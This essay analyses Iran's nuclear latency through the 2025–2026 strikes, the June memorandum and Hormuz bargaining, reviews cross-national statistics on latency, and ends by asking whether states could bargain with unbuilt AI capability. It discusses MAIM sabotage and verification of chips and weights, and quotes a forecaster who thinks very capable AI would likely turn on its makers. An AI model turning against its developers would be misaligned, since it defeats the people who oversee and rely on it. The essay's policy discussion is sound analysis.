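The two governments settled none of this before signing a 14-point memorandum of understanding on 17 June (18 June in Iran). The memorandum confirmed the ceasefire, ended the American blockade, reopened the strait and offered Iran economic benefits, including a broad waiver of oil sanctions. The governments gave themselves sixty days to agree on the rest. ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026) reports that control of the strait quickly became the main obstacle. The memorandum said only that Iran should use "its best efforts" to ensure safe passage.

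### Fighting after June

Fighting resumed in little more than a week. On 25 June a drone hit a cargo ship in the strait. The United States blamed Iran, and American aircraft struck Iranian military sites the next day. Iran fired on American bases in Kuwait and Bahrain. A heavier exchange followed in July. The United States hit more than eighty targets one night and ninety the next, and Trump said the ceasefire was "over". Iran announced on 18 July that it had stopped carrying out the memorandum, and the sixty days ran out in August without an agreement.

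The strikes became smaller after that but did not stop. On 2 November Trump told reporters that "we haven't been doing any fighting for months". *US Strikes Iran as Trump Says 'We Haven't Been Fighting for Months'* (Backus, 2026) cites an American official who told the Associated Press that US forces had struck Iranians firing missiles at them that same day. In the first week of December, ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported that the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though far less intensely than in the war's first weeks. CBS News' *Live Updates* reported that American forces had destroyed two mine-laying sea drones within a week.

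### The nuclear programme in early December 2026

Eighteen months after the first attack, IAEA inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites. Iran told the agency in November that it could not discuss resuming inspections there while the American president was threatening new attacks. The Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that Iran also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear work. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September, but it runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5% and has little bearing on whether Iran could build a bomb.

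The agency therefore can't confirm how much of the 440.9 kilograms is left or where it is. It believes Iran is keeping much of it in tunnels at Isfahan. On 13 November it reported "regular vehicular activity" around the entrance and asked for access as soon as possible. It has never inspected the new enrichment plant in the same complex and also wants design information on it. The Arms Control Association suspects that the agency fears Iran is moving some of the uranium towards that plant. The vehicles could also be there for repairs or to protect the site against another air raid, and nobody outside Iran can tell which without inspectors.

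Iran has refused to send its enriched uranium abroad. Foreign Ministry spokesman Esmaeil Baqaei ruled out moving it even to a neutral country (Cregor, *Iran rules out removal of enriched uranium*, 2026). Mohsen Rezaei, who runs the Supreme National Security Council, repeated the refusal after visiting Moscow (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*). On 6 December, Iran's mission in Vienna also rejected the idea of a 3% ceiling on enrichment (Press TV, *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment*, 2026).

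Members of parliament want to go further. In Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026), a senior member asks what use the treaty is after attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities. Parliament has several withdrawal bills ready and is waiting for the leadership to decide, according to RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026). Baqaei said in November that the debate was real but that Iran was still a member committed to its obligations.

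The bills work as a threat while they remain unpassed. Withdrawal would have less practical effect than it would have had in 2024, because Iran already keeps inspectors out of the most important sites. But Israel and the United States would probably take it as a sign that Iran had decided to build a bomb, and Iran could not use that fear as leverage again.

### How the three governments explain it

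Iran says that its nuclear programme is entirely peaceful and that its enemies attack it when it negotiates. "It was the Americans who bombed the negotiating table," Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said in December. His case is strong for June 2025, when Iran was attacked two days before the next round of talks, and for 2018, when the United States left an agreement that Iran was keeping. It is weaker for the summer of 2026, when attacks on merchant ships helped end the agreement then in force.

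Iran's account of the uranium is harder to accept. Vice President JD Vance asked in October why a country that did not want a nuclear weapon would need 60% enriched fuel. The question is fair, since uranium at that level has few civilian uses. Iran may have wanted something to trade, but its officials can't easily say so while insisting that the programme is entirely peaceful. Hossein Mousavian, a former nuclear negotiator, came closest in 2012 when he called enrichment a "virtual deterrent".

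Israel argues that waiting was too dangerous. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said on the day of the first attack that Iran had enough uranium for nine bombs and had recently taken steps to turn it into weapons. The IAEA's figures support his claim about the uranium. American intelligence had judged in March that Iran was not building a weapon, and Israel has not published enough evidence for outsiders to tell whether Iran had taken those steps. Israel had long doubted that inspectors could track the programme, and after October 2023 its leaders were much less willing to tolerate dangers they might misjudge. If a government can hide the final steps towards a bomb, as Iran probably could, an enemy that waits for proof may get it too late.

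Trump has defended the strikes in similar terms, saying on 4 November that he was "totally convinced" they were necessary and that he would order them again, calling it "the only answer". But the bombing did not remove the uranium, and it ended the inspections that had shown where the uranium was.

### Did latency fail to deter?

Rafsanjani's prediction was wrong. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (Brewer, 2026) finds that Iran's position on the threshold did not deter major attacks by Israel and later the United States, and that Iran became less secure as its nuclear capability grew between 2023 and 2025. In *Iran's Nuclear Tightrope* (Texas National Security Review, 2026), an interview about the article, Brewer says he is confident that no country will see Iran as a success worth copying.

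A defender of latency could argue that it helped protect Iran before 2024. Iran's enemies sabotaged its centrifuges and killed its scientists, but nobody openly bombed its plants for more than two decades after the world learned of Natanz. The fear that Iran might rush to build a bomb may have helped deter its enemies.

But Iran had other protection in those years. Hezbollah, the armed group it supports in Lebanon, had a large arsenal of rockets aimed at Israel. NUS Middle East Institute's *The Fallout from the Failure of Israeli and Iranian Deterrence* describes how Hezbollah lost much of its leadership and how the fall of Bashar al-Assad in Syria in December 2024 cut Iran's supply route to the group. Israel had also damaged Iran's air defences in October 2024. The attack on the nuclear plants came within eight months of those strikes, when Iran had more uranium enriched to 60% than ever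 before. If the uranium had been the main deterrent, Iran should have been at its safest then. The timing suggests that Hezbollah, the air defences and American caution had mattered more, though a change of president in Washington makes it impossible to separate their effects completely.

The second attack is even stronger evidence against the theory. By February 2026 the attackers had seen Iran go eight months after heavy bombing without producing a nuclear weapon, which weakened its threat to build one.

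### Did latency provoke the attacks?

The evidence that Iran's nuclear programme brought on an attack is strongest for June 2025. Israel gave the programme as its reason and used American help mainly against the enrichment plants. While the 2015 limits held, Israel complained about the deal but did not bomb the plants. Following the usual logic of a preventive strike, it attacked after Iran had dropped those limits and accumulated enough uranium for ten bombs.

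Brewer's finding does not prove this by itself, because insecurity may also have led Iran to seek more capability. Iran's stock of 60% uranium grew to almost two and a half times its size in the seven and a half months after Israel bombed the country in October 2024. Iranian leaders had just lost their air defences and were losing their allies, so they had an obvious reason to speed up enrichment. More capability may in turn have made Iran less secure, so the two could easily reinforce each other.

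Opportunity mattered too. Israel had wanted to destroy the plants for years, and Netanyahu had warned the UN about them in 2012. In 2025 Iran's air defences were damaged, Hezbollah was weakened and the American president was willing to help. If none of these conditions had held, the same stockpile might have led to more sanctions and sabotage instead.

Provocation explains the 2026 war less well. Iran had fewer working plants than in the previous June and may have been unable to reach some of its uranium. The attackers also had other reasons to strike, namely Iran's rebuilt missiles and the protests against its government, and they opened the war by killing its leaders. But the nuclear programme still played a part, because the attackers could not tell what had happened to the uranium or whether Iran would recover it.

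Iran's latency seems to have deterred neither attack, and it seems to have helped cause the first and, to a lesser extent, the second. The same capability had both effects because Iran was close enough to a bomb to alarm its enemies but far enough from one that they thought they could still stop it.

### What the strait bought and what the uranium might

The June memorandum gave Iran an end to the blockade and some relief from oil sanctions. Iran's ability to close the strait explains these terms better than its surviving uranium does. The memorandum required Iran to reopen the strait and let merchant ships through free of charge for sixty days, but left the future of the nuclear programme to later talks. Iran announced a full closure on 11 June, and Pakistan announced the agreement three days later. Iran had held the uranium since before the war without receiving any such offer.

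Closing a strait also suits this kind of bargaining better than threatening to build a bomb. The closure hurts other countries every day, and they can see at once when it ends. In early November American drivers were paying an average of $4.17 a gallon for petrol, and after the midterm elections Vance wrote, "The reason we lost is the war." A bomb that Iran might build next year doesn't put as much pressure on voters. A promise to reopen the strait is also easier to check than one to limit uranium, because ships can be counted by anyone and Iran's uranium can't now be counted at all. Iran told mediators it could reopen the strait within two days if Washington met its conditions (Euronews' *Iran says it can reopen Hormuz in two days* (2026)).

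Iranian leaders had threatened for decades to close the Strait of Hormuz, but that did not stop the United States from going to war either. This leverage may also be shrinking. US forces say they have guided more than 4,000 commercial ships through the strait in recent months, while their blockade of Iranian ports has turned back at least 163. Trump said on 12 November that the United States didn't need a deal because "we've got their money" and "we've got their Strait". In December Iran was still insisting on seven conditions for reopening the strait, and Araghchi was still offering to reopen it quickly if the United States met Iran's demands (Press TV, *Iran ready to swiftly reopen Strait of Hormuz if US meets demands*, 2026).

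The uranium still has some bargaining value. Washington has made its removal a central demand, and an Israeli television channel reported in October that the United States had offered not to attack again if Iran handed over its most enriched uranium, reopened the strait and ended attacks across the region. In the June talks, American negotiators were willing to release frozen Iranian money in stages as Iran carried out its side of an agreement. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Better Than Nothing Deals* estimates that the surviving stock is enough for roughly twelve weapons, a little more than the IAEA's measure implies.

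But Iran has not received what these offers promise. To get it, Iran would have to give up uranium it could not quickly replace, in return for a promise from the United States, which left the last agreement and has twice bombed Iran. Libya's experience gives it another reason to hesitate. Iran could ask for the benefits first, or ship the uranium in small lots, but the United States wants to provide them only as Iran carries out its side of the deal. Meanwhile, the uranium still gives Israel a reason to attack again. Trump said in December that new Israeli strikes would "make sense" once Israel had formed a government.

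A stockpile is also harder to bargain away when no one can inspect it. If some of the stock is still under rubble, Washington can't be sure whether a shipment of 300 kilograms would leave Iran with 140 or with none. Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026) quotes the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, saying in June that "intentions are not enough". Keeping inspectors away may preserve some doubt about what Iran could build, but that doubt also reduces the concessions Iran can get for stopping.

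### What Volpe and Fuhrmann expected

Volpe's theory describes the years after 2021 well. Iran got less as it moved from the middle of his curve to its far end. The theory predicts punishment there unless the state's promise is strong, and Iran was bombed in 2025. The War on the Rocks analysis similarly suggests that Iran "overplayed its hand". The theory is less useful for explaining why Iran's promise was weak, because much of that weakness came from outside the nuclear programme. In 2015 Iran made a promise strong enough for six other governments to accept, but the United States did not keep its own promise three years later, and Iran's leaders have treated every later offer with that in mind.

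Fuhrmann's April 2025 assessment has a mixed record. He wrote that Iran was "well positioned for success" on the technology, but that how others saw its intentions was a problem. Because some American and Israeli officials already believed that Iran was determined to build a bomb, he ruled out deterrence by proliferation and expected calls for an attack. Israel attacked two months later. He also thought a new deal might be "dead on arrival" if Washington could not be persuaded to accept some Iranian enrichment, which is close to what happened in the spring talks.

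Fuhrmann was too hopeful that Iran could still deter by delayed attack or by doubt if it convinced its enemies that enough of its programme would survive. He thought convincing them would be easier than it seemed because uranium and centrifuges can be moved and hidden. The uranium appears to have survived, which supports his technical judgement. But its survival did not deter Israel, because Israel expected to detect any attempt to recover the material and then bomb again. Fuhrmann's article discusses whether a first strike could disarm Iran but gives little attention to an enemy prepared to keep striking. Against such an enemy, a latent state needs time and secrecy after the attack as well as surviving material.

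Iran is also a problem for Fuhrmann's idea of restraint. If American intelligence was right, Iran's leaders had not decided to build a bomb, so by his definition the programme was restrained and instability should have been unlikely. He can reply that restraint reassures only those who can see it, and he wrote in his April article that American officials would have to perceive Iran as restrained. That is reasonable, but it brings him close to Volpe's doubts about whether a state so near a bomb can reassure anyone.

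## What the statistics show across countries

Iran's experience may be unusual. Political scientists have compared dozens of states over several decades to find out whether latency generally protects countries or endangers them, and their results conflict. In some analyses, other countries start fewer conflicts with latent states. In others, latency provides no protection and makes sanctions more likely. More recently, Fuhrmann has found that the effect depends on whether the state is racing to build a bomb.

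### Counting the plants

Researchers' estimates of the number of latent states used to range from 34 to 69. Many researchers judged a country's potential from indirect signs such as steel output, electricity supply and the number of chemists. One such index gave Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela the highest possible score for 2001, though none of them could make fissile material.

Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach instead counted enrichment and reprocessing plants. Their Nuclear Latency dataset, published in 2015, includes every such plant they could find from 1939 to 2012. They started with the 69 countries that had ever run a research reactor, assuming that any other country was unlikely to have built one of these plants. They then searched trade journals, IAEA records and other sources one country at a time. They listed a plant only if at least two independent sources confirmed it, and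 ruled out a country if at least five sources indicated that it had never sought one. This eliminated 38 countries and left 31.

Fuhrmann and Tkach list a plant once construction starts, even if it never worked. Two technologies at one site count as two plants, and equipment moved to a new site counts again, as when Iran transferred its centrifuge work from Tehran to Natanz. Their list has 241 plants. The number in operation peaked in 1987, when 22 countries were running 99 plants.

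About 40% of the plants are laboratory plants, which show that a process works. Another 30% or so are pilot plants, which usually come before large-scale production, and about 30% are commercial plants, which operate on an industrial scale. Researchers can decide how large a plant has to be before its owner counts as latent. In their own analysis, Fuhrmann and Tkach counted any state without nuclear weapons that had at least one working plant of any size. Yugoslavia, which could separate only small amounts of plutonium in a laboratory, therefore counts as latent in the same way as Japan.

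In a December 2024 talk on his book, Fuhrmann gave a newer count of about 250 sites in 33 countries. He checked the earlier decades partly against a declassified CIA list of the world's known enrichment and reprocessing capabilities from the 1970s. He was less sure of recent years, because some plants may still be secret. Adding a country or two matters more here than in most international statistics, because only about thirty countries have ever had such plants and a third of those left the latent group by building a bomb.

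Another problem is that 21 of the original 31 countries built at least one plant covertly. The dataset gives the year a plant began operating, but foreign governments may have learned of it years later, and it could not have deterred them until they did. Fuhrmann and Tkach recorded which plants began in secret, so other researchers can separate them, but their own analysis of disputes treats known and hidden plants alike.

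### Do latent states face fewer disputes?

Fuhrmann and Tkach added latency to an existing statistical model of nuclear weapons and conflict. The data cover 1945 to 2000 and have a row for every possible challenger and target in each year. China and Japan, for example, have two rows for 1990, one with each country as the challenger. Each row shows whether the challenger started a militarised dispute, meaning that it threatened, displayed or used force.

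They found that a target state with nuclear latency was nearly 40% less likely to face a dispute, after allowing for military strength, alliances, distance, democracy and other influences. The absolute change is small because most pairs of countries have nothing to fight about. A later analysis of similar data put the chance that a typical state without latency would start a dispute with a given country at about 15 in 100,000 per year. Cutting a risk of that size by 40% would lower it to about 9 in 100,000. The same percentage cut would be a larger absolute reduction between neighbours with a border quarrel, because their risk is higher to begin with.

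Latent states also seemed more aggressive, since they were 77% more likely to start disputes. That difference was no longer statistically significant once Fuhrmann and Tkach accounted for which challengers had active weapons programmes. Their finding about targets still held after the same check. They called their results "far from definitive" and noted that they had shown a correlation but had not established that latency caused the drop in disputes.

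The finding is also broader than Fuhrmann's theory predicts, since the theory holds that latency deters only serious threats. The dispute records include very minor incidents, such as the 2006 Russian flight into Japanese airspace, which Fuhrmann uses as an example of something too small to deter. A footnote in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* lists that flight as case 4,475 in a later edition of the records. If latency can't prevent incidents like that, it is hard to see why it should be linked to a 40% drop in disputes of all kinds. Part of the drop may come from other traits latent states share, such as wealth or powerful allies, that the model did not fully capture.

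### The case that latency is a burden

Mehta and Whitlark (2017), in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, reached almost the opposite conclusion, that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". They found no significant link between having enrichment or reprocessing plants and being targeted in violent disputes. Latent states were no more likely to succeed when they made demands backed by threats. They were significantly more likely to face American economic sanctions, and also more likely to start disputes.

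Mehta and Whitlark applied this to Iran, which the 2015 agreement had left with working enrichment plants. They expected latency to do more harm than good to Iran's economy and security, and they thought this should calm fears that the agreement would make Iran more powerful. Their forecast of harm was good. But an American president did much of the economic damage by leaving the agreement and restoring the sanctions, so the forecast may have come true for reasons that the statistics don't cover.

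Their evidence on sanctions is more persuasive than their evidence on deterrence. Failing to find a significant deterrent effect does not show that there is none, especially when the event is rare. Violent disputes are rarer than disputes in general, so a moderate effect on them would be harder to detect. The sanctions result does not have that weakness, but it may reflect suspicious programmes more than the plants themselves. The Netherlands, for example, has enriched uranium on a commercial scale for decades without facing American sanctions for it.

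Later work with the Fuhrmann and Tkach dataset has not settled whether latent states are targeted less often. Researchers who used one row per country per year, for 1939 to 2004, found that latency had no significant effect on whether a country became a target. An analysis that used pairs of countries found that challengers targeted latent states less often, even when it compared each pair only with itself at other times. Both used the same list of plants, so the list can't explain why their results differ.

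Each way of arranging the data has a weakness. With one row per country, a researcher can't properly account for who the possible attacker is, although Japan's risk of a dispute with North Korea differs from its risk of one with Portugal. Using one row per pair of countries solves this but makes the evidence look more plentiful than it is, because the same Japanese plants appear in well over a hundred rows every year, once for each possible challenger. Fuhrmann and Tkach adjusted their margins of error for the repetition of each pair from year to year, but not for the same latency appearing in all of a target's rows, so their result is probably less certain than it looks.

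The later analyses agree with Mehta and Whitlark that latent states start more disputes. The analysis that used pairs of states put the increase at about 40% and traced it to dictators who face few checks from their own party, army or officials. These leaders were also nearly twice as likely as others to seek the plants. If this explanation is right, a latent state's aggression depends heavily on who governs it, and an average across all latent states describes neither Japan nor Saddam Hussein's Iraq well.

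### What Washington offers latent states

Data on disputes and sanctions do not capture the gains that Volpe studies, such as aid or better relations. In *Atomic Ambiguity*, Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark (2022) looked at whether the United States becomes more cooperative towards states that acquire the technology. They counted American overtures to each country using event data, which are records of individual dealings between governments.

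The US response depended on the size of the plants and on whether the state hid them. The United States made more cooperative overtures to countries that openly operated laboratory plants, and fewer to countries that worked hard to keep laboratory or pilot plants secret. Mattiacci and colleagues argue that Washington can't be sure whether an open laboratory is meant for power stations or for weapons, so it has a reason to be friendly while it can still persuade the government to stop.

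This is some of the best statistical support for the idea that a modest capability can bring rewards. It fits Volpe's view that a state gains most well before it is close to a bomb, though he usually requires a working plant rather than just a laboratory. It is harder to reconcile with Fuhrmann's expectation that larger plants bring more influence.

But an overture may be only an offer of talks, which is much less than the return of Okinawa or a supply of oil. Friendly relations may also have come first. Twenty-seven of the 31 countries in the Fuhrmann and Tkach dataset had foreign help with at least one plant, and a government on good terms with Washington finds it easier to get help and has less reason to hide what it builds. Secrecy may likewise reflect relations that were already bad.

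### Fuhrmann's test

In *Reaping Rewards*, the main statistical chapter of *Influence Without Arms*, Fuhrmann (2024) tries to address this problem by studying what changes when a state first becomes latent. He covers fatal military disputes, international crises, foreign policy preferences and American troop deployments.

In his talk, Fuhrmann explained the method using UN votes by pairs of rival states between 1946 and 2010. He compared how each pair's votes changed after one rival became latent with how votes changed over the same years in similar pairs where neither did. Comparing latent states directly with others would be misleading, because a country like Japan differs from most countries in many ways besides its latency.

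Suppose two rivals score 50 on an index of similar voting, and the score rises to 58 after one of them opens an enrichment plant. A comparison pair with a similar history but no new plant goes from 50 to 53. The first pair would probably have gained about 3 points anyway, so the estimated effect of the plant is the remaining 5 points, or 10% of the starting score. Statisticians call this method difference-in-differences. Choosing comparison pairs with similar histories is called matching, and Fuhrmann also gave more weight to the pairs that resembled each other most.

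He then separated restrained programmes from unrestrained ones, with very different results.

| Outcome after a state gains enrichment or reprocessing | Restrained programme | Unrestrained programme |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of rivals' UN votes | 8% to 12% greater, for at least six years | 10% to 32% smaller |
| International crises | Fewer | Deterrence much less reliable |
| Rivals' own nuclear weapons | Rivals less likely to build them | Arms races |
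| Preventive attack | Less reason for one, in theory | Significant risk |

American allies with restrained programmes also received more US troops after a short delay. Fuhrmann thinks Washington sends them to reassure an ally it fears might otherwise build a bomb. In *Matthew Fuhrmann's "Influence without Arms"*, a short summary of the book, Fuhrmann (2024) takes the overall result as evidence that latent deterrence can work but is risky, especially if others believe the state is racing for a bomb.

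The split could explain why earlier researchers found so little. If half the latent states in a sample become 10% closer to their rivals and the other half become 10% more distant, a researcher who groups them all together will find an average effect of zero, even though latency affected every state.

Fuhrmann and Tkach had already included weapons programmes in their 2015 model, but only as a separate influence on disputes. They therefore assumed that a new plant has the same effect whether or not the country is seeking a bomb. In his book, Fuhrmann lets the effect differ.

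### How much the test can show

This design is better than the earlier ones because it removes lasting differences between countries. Japan was rich and allied to the United States both before and after it had plants, so neither fact can explain a change that came after the plants. But even with matching on earlier history, the design can't remove the effect of something else that changed at about the same time. Argentina announced in November 1983 that it could enrich uranium, and an elected president replaced its military rulers the next month. Its relations with Brazil improved greatly in the following years, and the change of government is at least as likely a reason as the enrichment.

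UN votes are also an imperfect measure of influence, because they show that two rivals have moved closer but not which of them moved. A state with a new plant may soften its own foreign policy to convince its rival that it is peaceful, and the votes would then converge even though the rival had conceded nothing. Fuhrmann compares his result with Henry Kissinger's prediction that Iran's latency would make other countries shift towards Tehran. That would be influence, but the same figures could come from Tehran shifting towards them. A UN vote also commits a state to little, so even a real shift by the rival may have little to do with what it would accept in a dispute over territory or trade.

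The troop figures come closer to measuring a real concession, because deployments are expensive. The main doubt is that an ally that suddenly feels threatened may build a plant and ask for troops in the same few years, and Washington may send them because of the threat rather than the plant. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare allies that faced similar new dangers but did not all build plants, and there are few of those.

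### Who counts as restrained

Most of Fuhrmann's result depends on how he divided the programmes. He classified them by what the latent state was actually doing, but a rival decides whether to attack based on what it believes at the time.

Fuhrmann acknowledged this in his talk, saying that countries often see the same programme differently, and that officials within one government do too, as some Israelis disagreed with Netanyahu about Iran. He had planned a mainly statistical book with a few case studies, but because of this difficulty he relied mainly on case studies instead, and he now regards the statistics as "kind of secondary". That is a fair judgement of what they can prove, so much of the support for his theory has to come from Japan, West Germany and the other individual cases.

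Hindsight can also make the pattern look neater than it was. Fuhrmann believes that states rarely abandon a bomb once they have fully committed to building it, and that most apparent reversals were by governments that had been hedging all along. He may be right, but a government could also want a bomb, then make peace with its main rival and lose interest. If historians later class it as a hedger because it stopped, the statistics will show a restrained programme followed by better relations, even though the better relations caused the restraint. To avoid this, someone would have to classify each programme using only what was known in a given year, without being told what happened next.

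Other research casts doubt on whether governments can signal restraint convincingly. A study of which countries become targets after developing nuclear capacity found that those led by former rebels faced significantly more disputes than those with other leaders. Costly signals of peaceful intent did not seem to change other governments' beliefs. If suspicion depends mainly on who the leader is, Fuhrmann's advice to show restraint would help governments that others already trust but do little for one like Iran's.

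### States that are already in danger

Countries that seek these plants tend to face threats already. South Korea wanted one because it feared losing American protection, and Pakistan wanted a bomb because India was its enemy. Such countries face more disputes than most, whatever they build. If a statistical model doesn't fully account for this, it will make latency look more dangerous than it is and may hide a real deterrent effect. Mehta and Whitlark's finding on deterrence is open to this objection.

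Other countries acquired the plants because they were rich and had large nuclear power industries. Germany, Japan and the Netherlands were also American allies, and few governments would have attacked them even without the plants. Including them makes latency look more protective than it is, which may have skewed Fuhrmann and Tkach's result. The two errors bias the estimate in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. Researchers try to correct for both by controlling for rivalries, alliances and wealth, but they do so in different ways, and with so few latent states, those differences can determine the result.

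The statistics also count some of the most relevant attacks as attacks on states without latency. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007 because it feared a Syrian bomb, but the attack falls into this group because Syria had no known enrichment or reprocessing plant. The states that do become latent are the ones whose enemies failed to stop them or never tried. Their later safety is therefore a poor guide to the risks for a country that is only starting to build, which must first get through the more dangerous years.

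### The years after 2012

The main dataset ends in 2012, and some analyses stop earlier. Fuhrmann and Tkach's dispute data end in 2000, and the UN voting data in Fuhrmann's book end in 2010. Fuhrmann was still presenting data for 1939 to 2012 in a talk on 21 May 2025, about three weeks before Israel bombed Iran's enrichment plants.

The data end before Iran enriched uranium to 60% and before two countries openly bombed its working plants. In the years they cover, preventive attacks usually hit a single reactor or an unfinished site, and the attacker then left. The data contain almost nothing about an enemy that can watch a bombed country from above and return whenever rebuilding starts, so an average from those years can't show how well latency works against such an enemy.

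Adding the recent years would not help much. In a dataset of country pairs, 195 countries produce 37,830 rows for 2025, and the Israeli and American attacks on Iran would change two of them, so the average would barely move. Researchers would also have to classify Iran's disputed programme as restrained or unrestrained, and that choice would determine whether the attacks counted against Fuhrmann's theory or in its favour.

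## Could a state bargain with AI capability it has not yet built or used?

In *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, an article for the security publication Lawfare, Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026) argue that Europe should follow Japan's nuclear example and develop "AI latency", the ability to build a "good enough" model quickly in a crisis. They think Europe can't afford to compete with the American and Chinese companies that make the most capable systems, and cite an estimate that a fully independent European digital industry would take $300 billion and a decade to build. But if Europe relied entirely on foreign AI, it would have nothing to fall back on if the supply stopped.

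The plan would start with a few willing countries. Each would need some national expertise in open-weight models, which developers publish so that others can run and adapt them. France might rely on Mistral, and Germany on its Sovereign Tech Agency. Together the countries would practise adapting the best open models, as Singapore has done with its SEA-LION programme, and pay for shared computers and data. They would also train engineers and get government offices used to switching suppliers. They would agree in advance on what counts as a crisis, such as sudden export restrictions, and make a commitment modelled on NATO's Article 5.

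This is mainly insurance, because Europe would use the capacity only after losing access to foreign AI and would ask for nothing in return for leaving it unused. Ward-Jackson and McBride say that AI latency would bring deterrence as well as resilience. Presumably they mean that a foreign government would gain less from cutting Europe off if Europe could replace most of what it had lost. But the United States would lose little if Europe trained a system weaker than those American companies already sell, whereas a Japanese bomb would put Japan's rivals in real danger.

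### From insurance to a threat

To extract concessions, a state would need a more alarming kind of AI latency, the ability to field a much more capable system soon after deciding to. Suppose a government has the chips to train a system much more capable than any in use, or has already trained one but not used it. It threatens to train or deploy the system unless a rival lifts its export controls, and promises to hold back if the rival agrees. No government is known to have made such an offer, and Ward-Jackson and McBride don't suggest one. Arguments for and against it rest on the nuclear record and on AI research written for other purposes.

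The nuclear record suggests that a government bargaining with AI capability it has not yet built or used would first have to show that it was really holding back. In the worked example of nuclear bargaining, the most a target would pay was (*r* − *p*) × *D*, where *r* was the chance that the state would go ahead if refused, *p* was the chance that it would go ahead even if paid, and *D* was the harm to the target. If a rival puts *r* at 95% and *p* at 90%, it will pay no more than 5% of the harm it fears. Companies in the United States and China are already racing to build better AI systems for commercial reasons, so if either government promised to hold back, *p* would start high.

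AI latency may also lose its value quickly. A state that withholds an AI system is bargaining with a lead that others can close, whereas Japan's plutonium remains usable in a bomb whatever its neighbours build. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If that is right, Washington would have to win its concession within that time or lose most of the advantage it was offering to withhold.

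### What a rival could see and measure

Nuclear bargaining depends on plants and material that other governments can watch. The nearest equivalent in AI is the supply of advanced chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares these chips to uranium. Training a leading model takes thousands of them, and only a few companies can design or make them. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a plan from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for the United States and China to slow AI development together. The group estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips, because most are in enormous data centres and sales records would lead to many of the others.

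But counting chips does not show how good a state's AI is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that cost much less to develop than leading American ones. Its developers credited better algorithms, among other things, and senior American officials said they were surprised. Satellites can't photograph an algorithm. Outsiders would also struggle to confirm that a government had given up a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because it could hand over one copy and keep another.

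A rival would also need to know how far the state was from a dangerous system. The IAEA defines a significant quantity of uranium, but AI has no equivalent unit. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities. They therefore propose cautious limits that would ban training runs using more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval for those above 10²². By their figures, DeepSeek-R1 had already used about four times the upper limit.

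MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that even developers can't predict how well their next model will find software flaws, and that they can improve a model considerably after training it. It also argues that the "breakout" distance could be extremely short, because the same abilities that let AI write ordinary software might soon let it produce a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal.

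AI progress may also be fastest at the end. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models development from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months in his scenario, and the first half of the progress takes about 15 of those months. Most of the work in uranium enrichment also comes early, but physicists know what the last step produces. A government threatening to take the last step in AI would be asking its rival to believe a forecast. The rival might ignore it, or might decide that waiting for proof was too dangerous, as Israel did with Iran.

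### Whether the rival would be afraid, and of what

Some governments might be very afraid of how another state would use AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers the possibility that other countries will expect the United States to use powerful AI to threaten their survival, which it calls "trampling". The researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, in an interview with Rodriguez, discuss whether AI could find and destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons. They say that if AI did undermine nuclear deterrence, it could give one state an unrivalled ability to threaten and coerce others. The harm in the formula would then be enormous, and even a small chance of preventing it could be worth a large concession.

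But a state that built such a system might also endanger itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that this makes AI extremely different from nuclear weapons, which hardly ever threaten their owner. He thinks that under current conditions, very capable AI systems would more likely than not turn on their makers. A government that agreed with him would be reluctant to carry out a threat to build such a system, while a government that disagreed would expect to gain so much from it that it might refuse any offer to give it up. The threat would be most useful to leaders who thought the system too risky to build for its own sake but worth building if a rival refused to cooperate.

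Such leaders would face the same dilemma as a nuclear state, which has to make others believe both its threat and its promise to stop. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests ways for a leading state to reassure others, such as writing respect for their sovereignty into the rules its AI systems follow, or limiting which officials can use them. These measures address how a state would use powerful AI, but to show that it wasn't building a stronger system, it would have to let others monitor its data centres. Rodriguez and Cox report that the initial monitoring equipment would cost a few billion dollars and add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

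That cost is small compared with what is at stake, so it is unlikely to be the main obstacle. North Korea's secret enrichment and the American exit from the Iran deal suggest that concealment and broken promises would be bigger obstacles.

### Sabotage in place of a preventive strike

A rival that feared the next step could also try to stop it by force. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this, and they want to turn it into a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, a state that bids aggressively to dominate AI has to expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might begin with covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks, then bomb data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the red line at fully automated AI research by thousands of AI systems at once. He thinks this research would probably take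 months to produce superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, and that other countries would be able to notice and disrupt it.

If MAIM worked as intended, a state could gain little by threatening to build a dominant system. In Spaniel's model of nuclear bargaining, a rival that can credibly threaten a preventive strike concedes nothing. If that result also holds for AI, it suggests that AI latency would bring concessions only where sabotage was unreliable or too dangerous to attempt.

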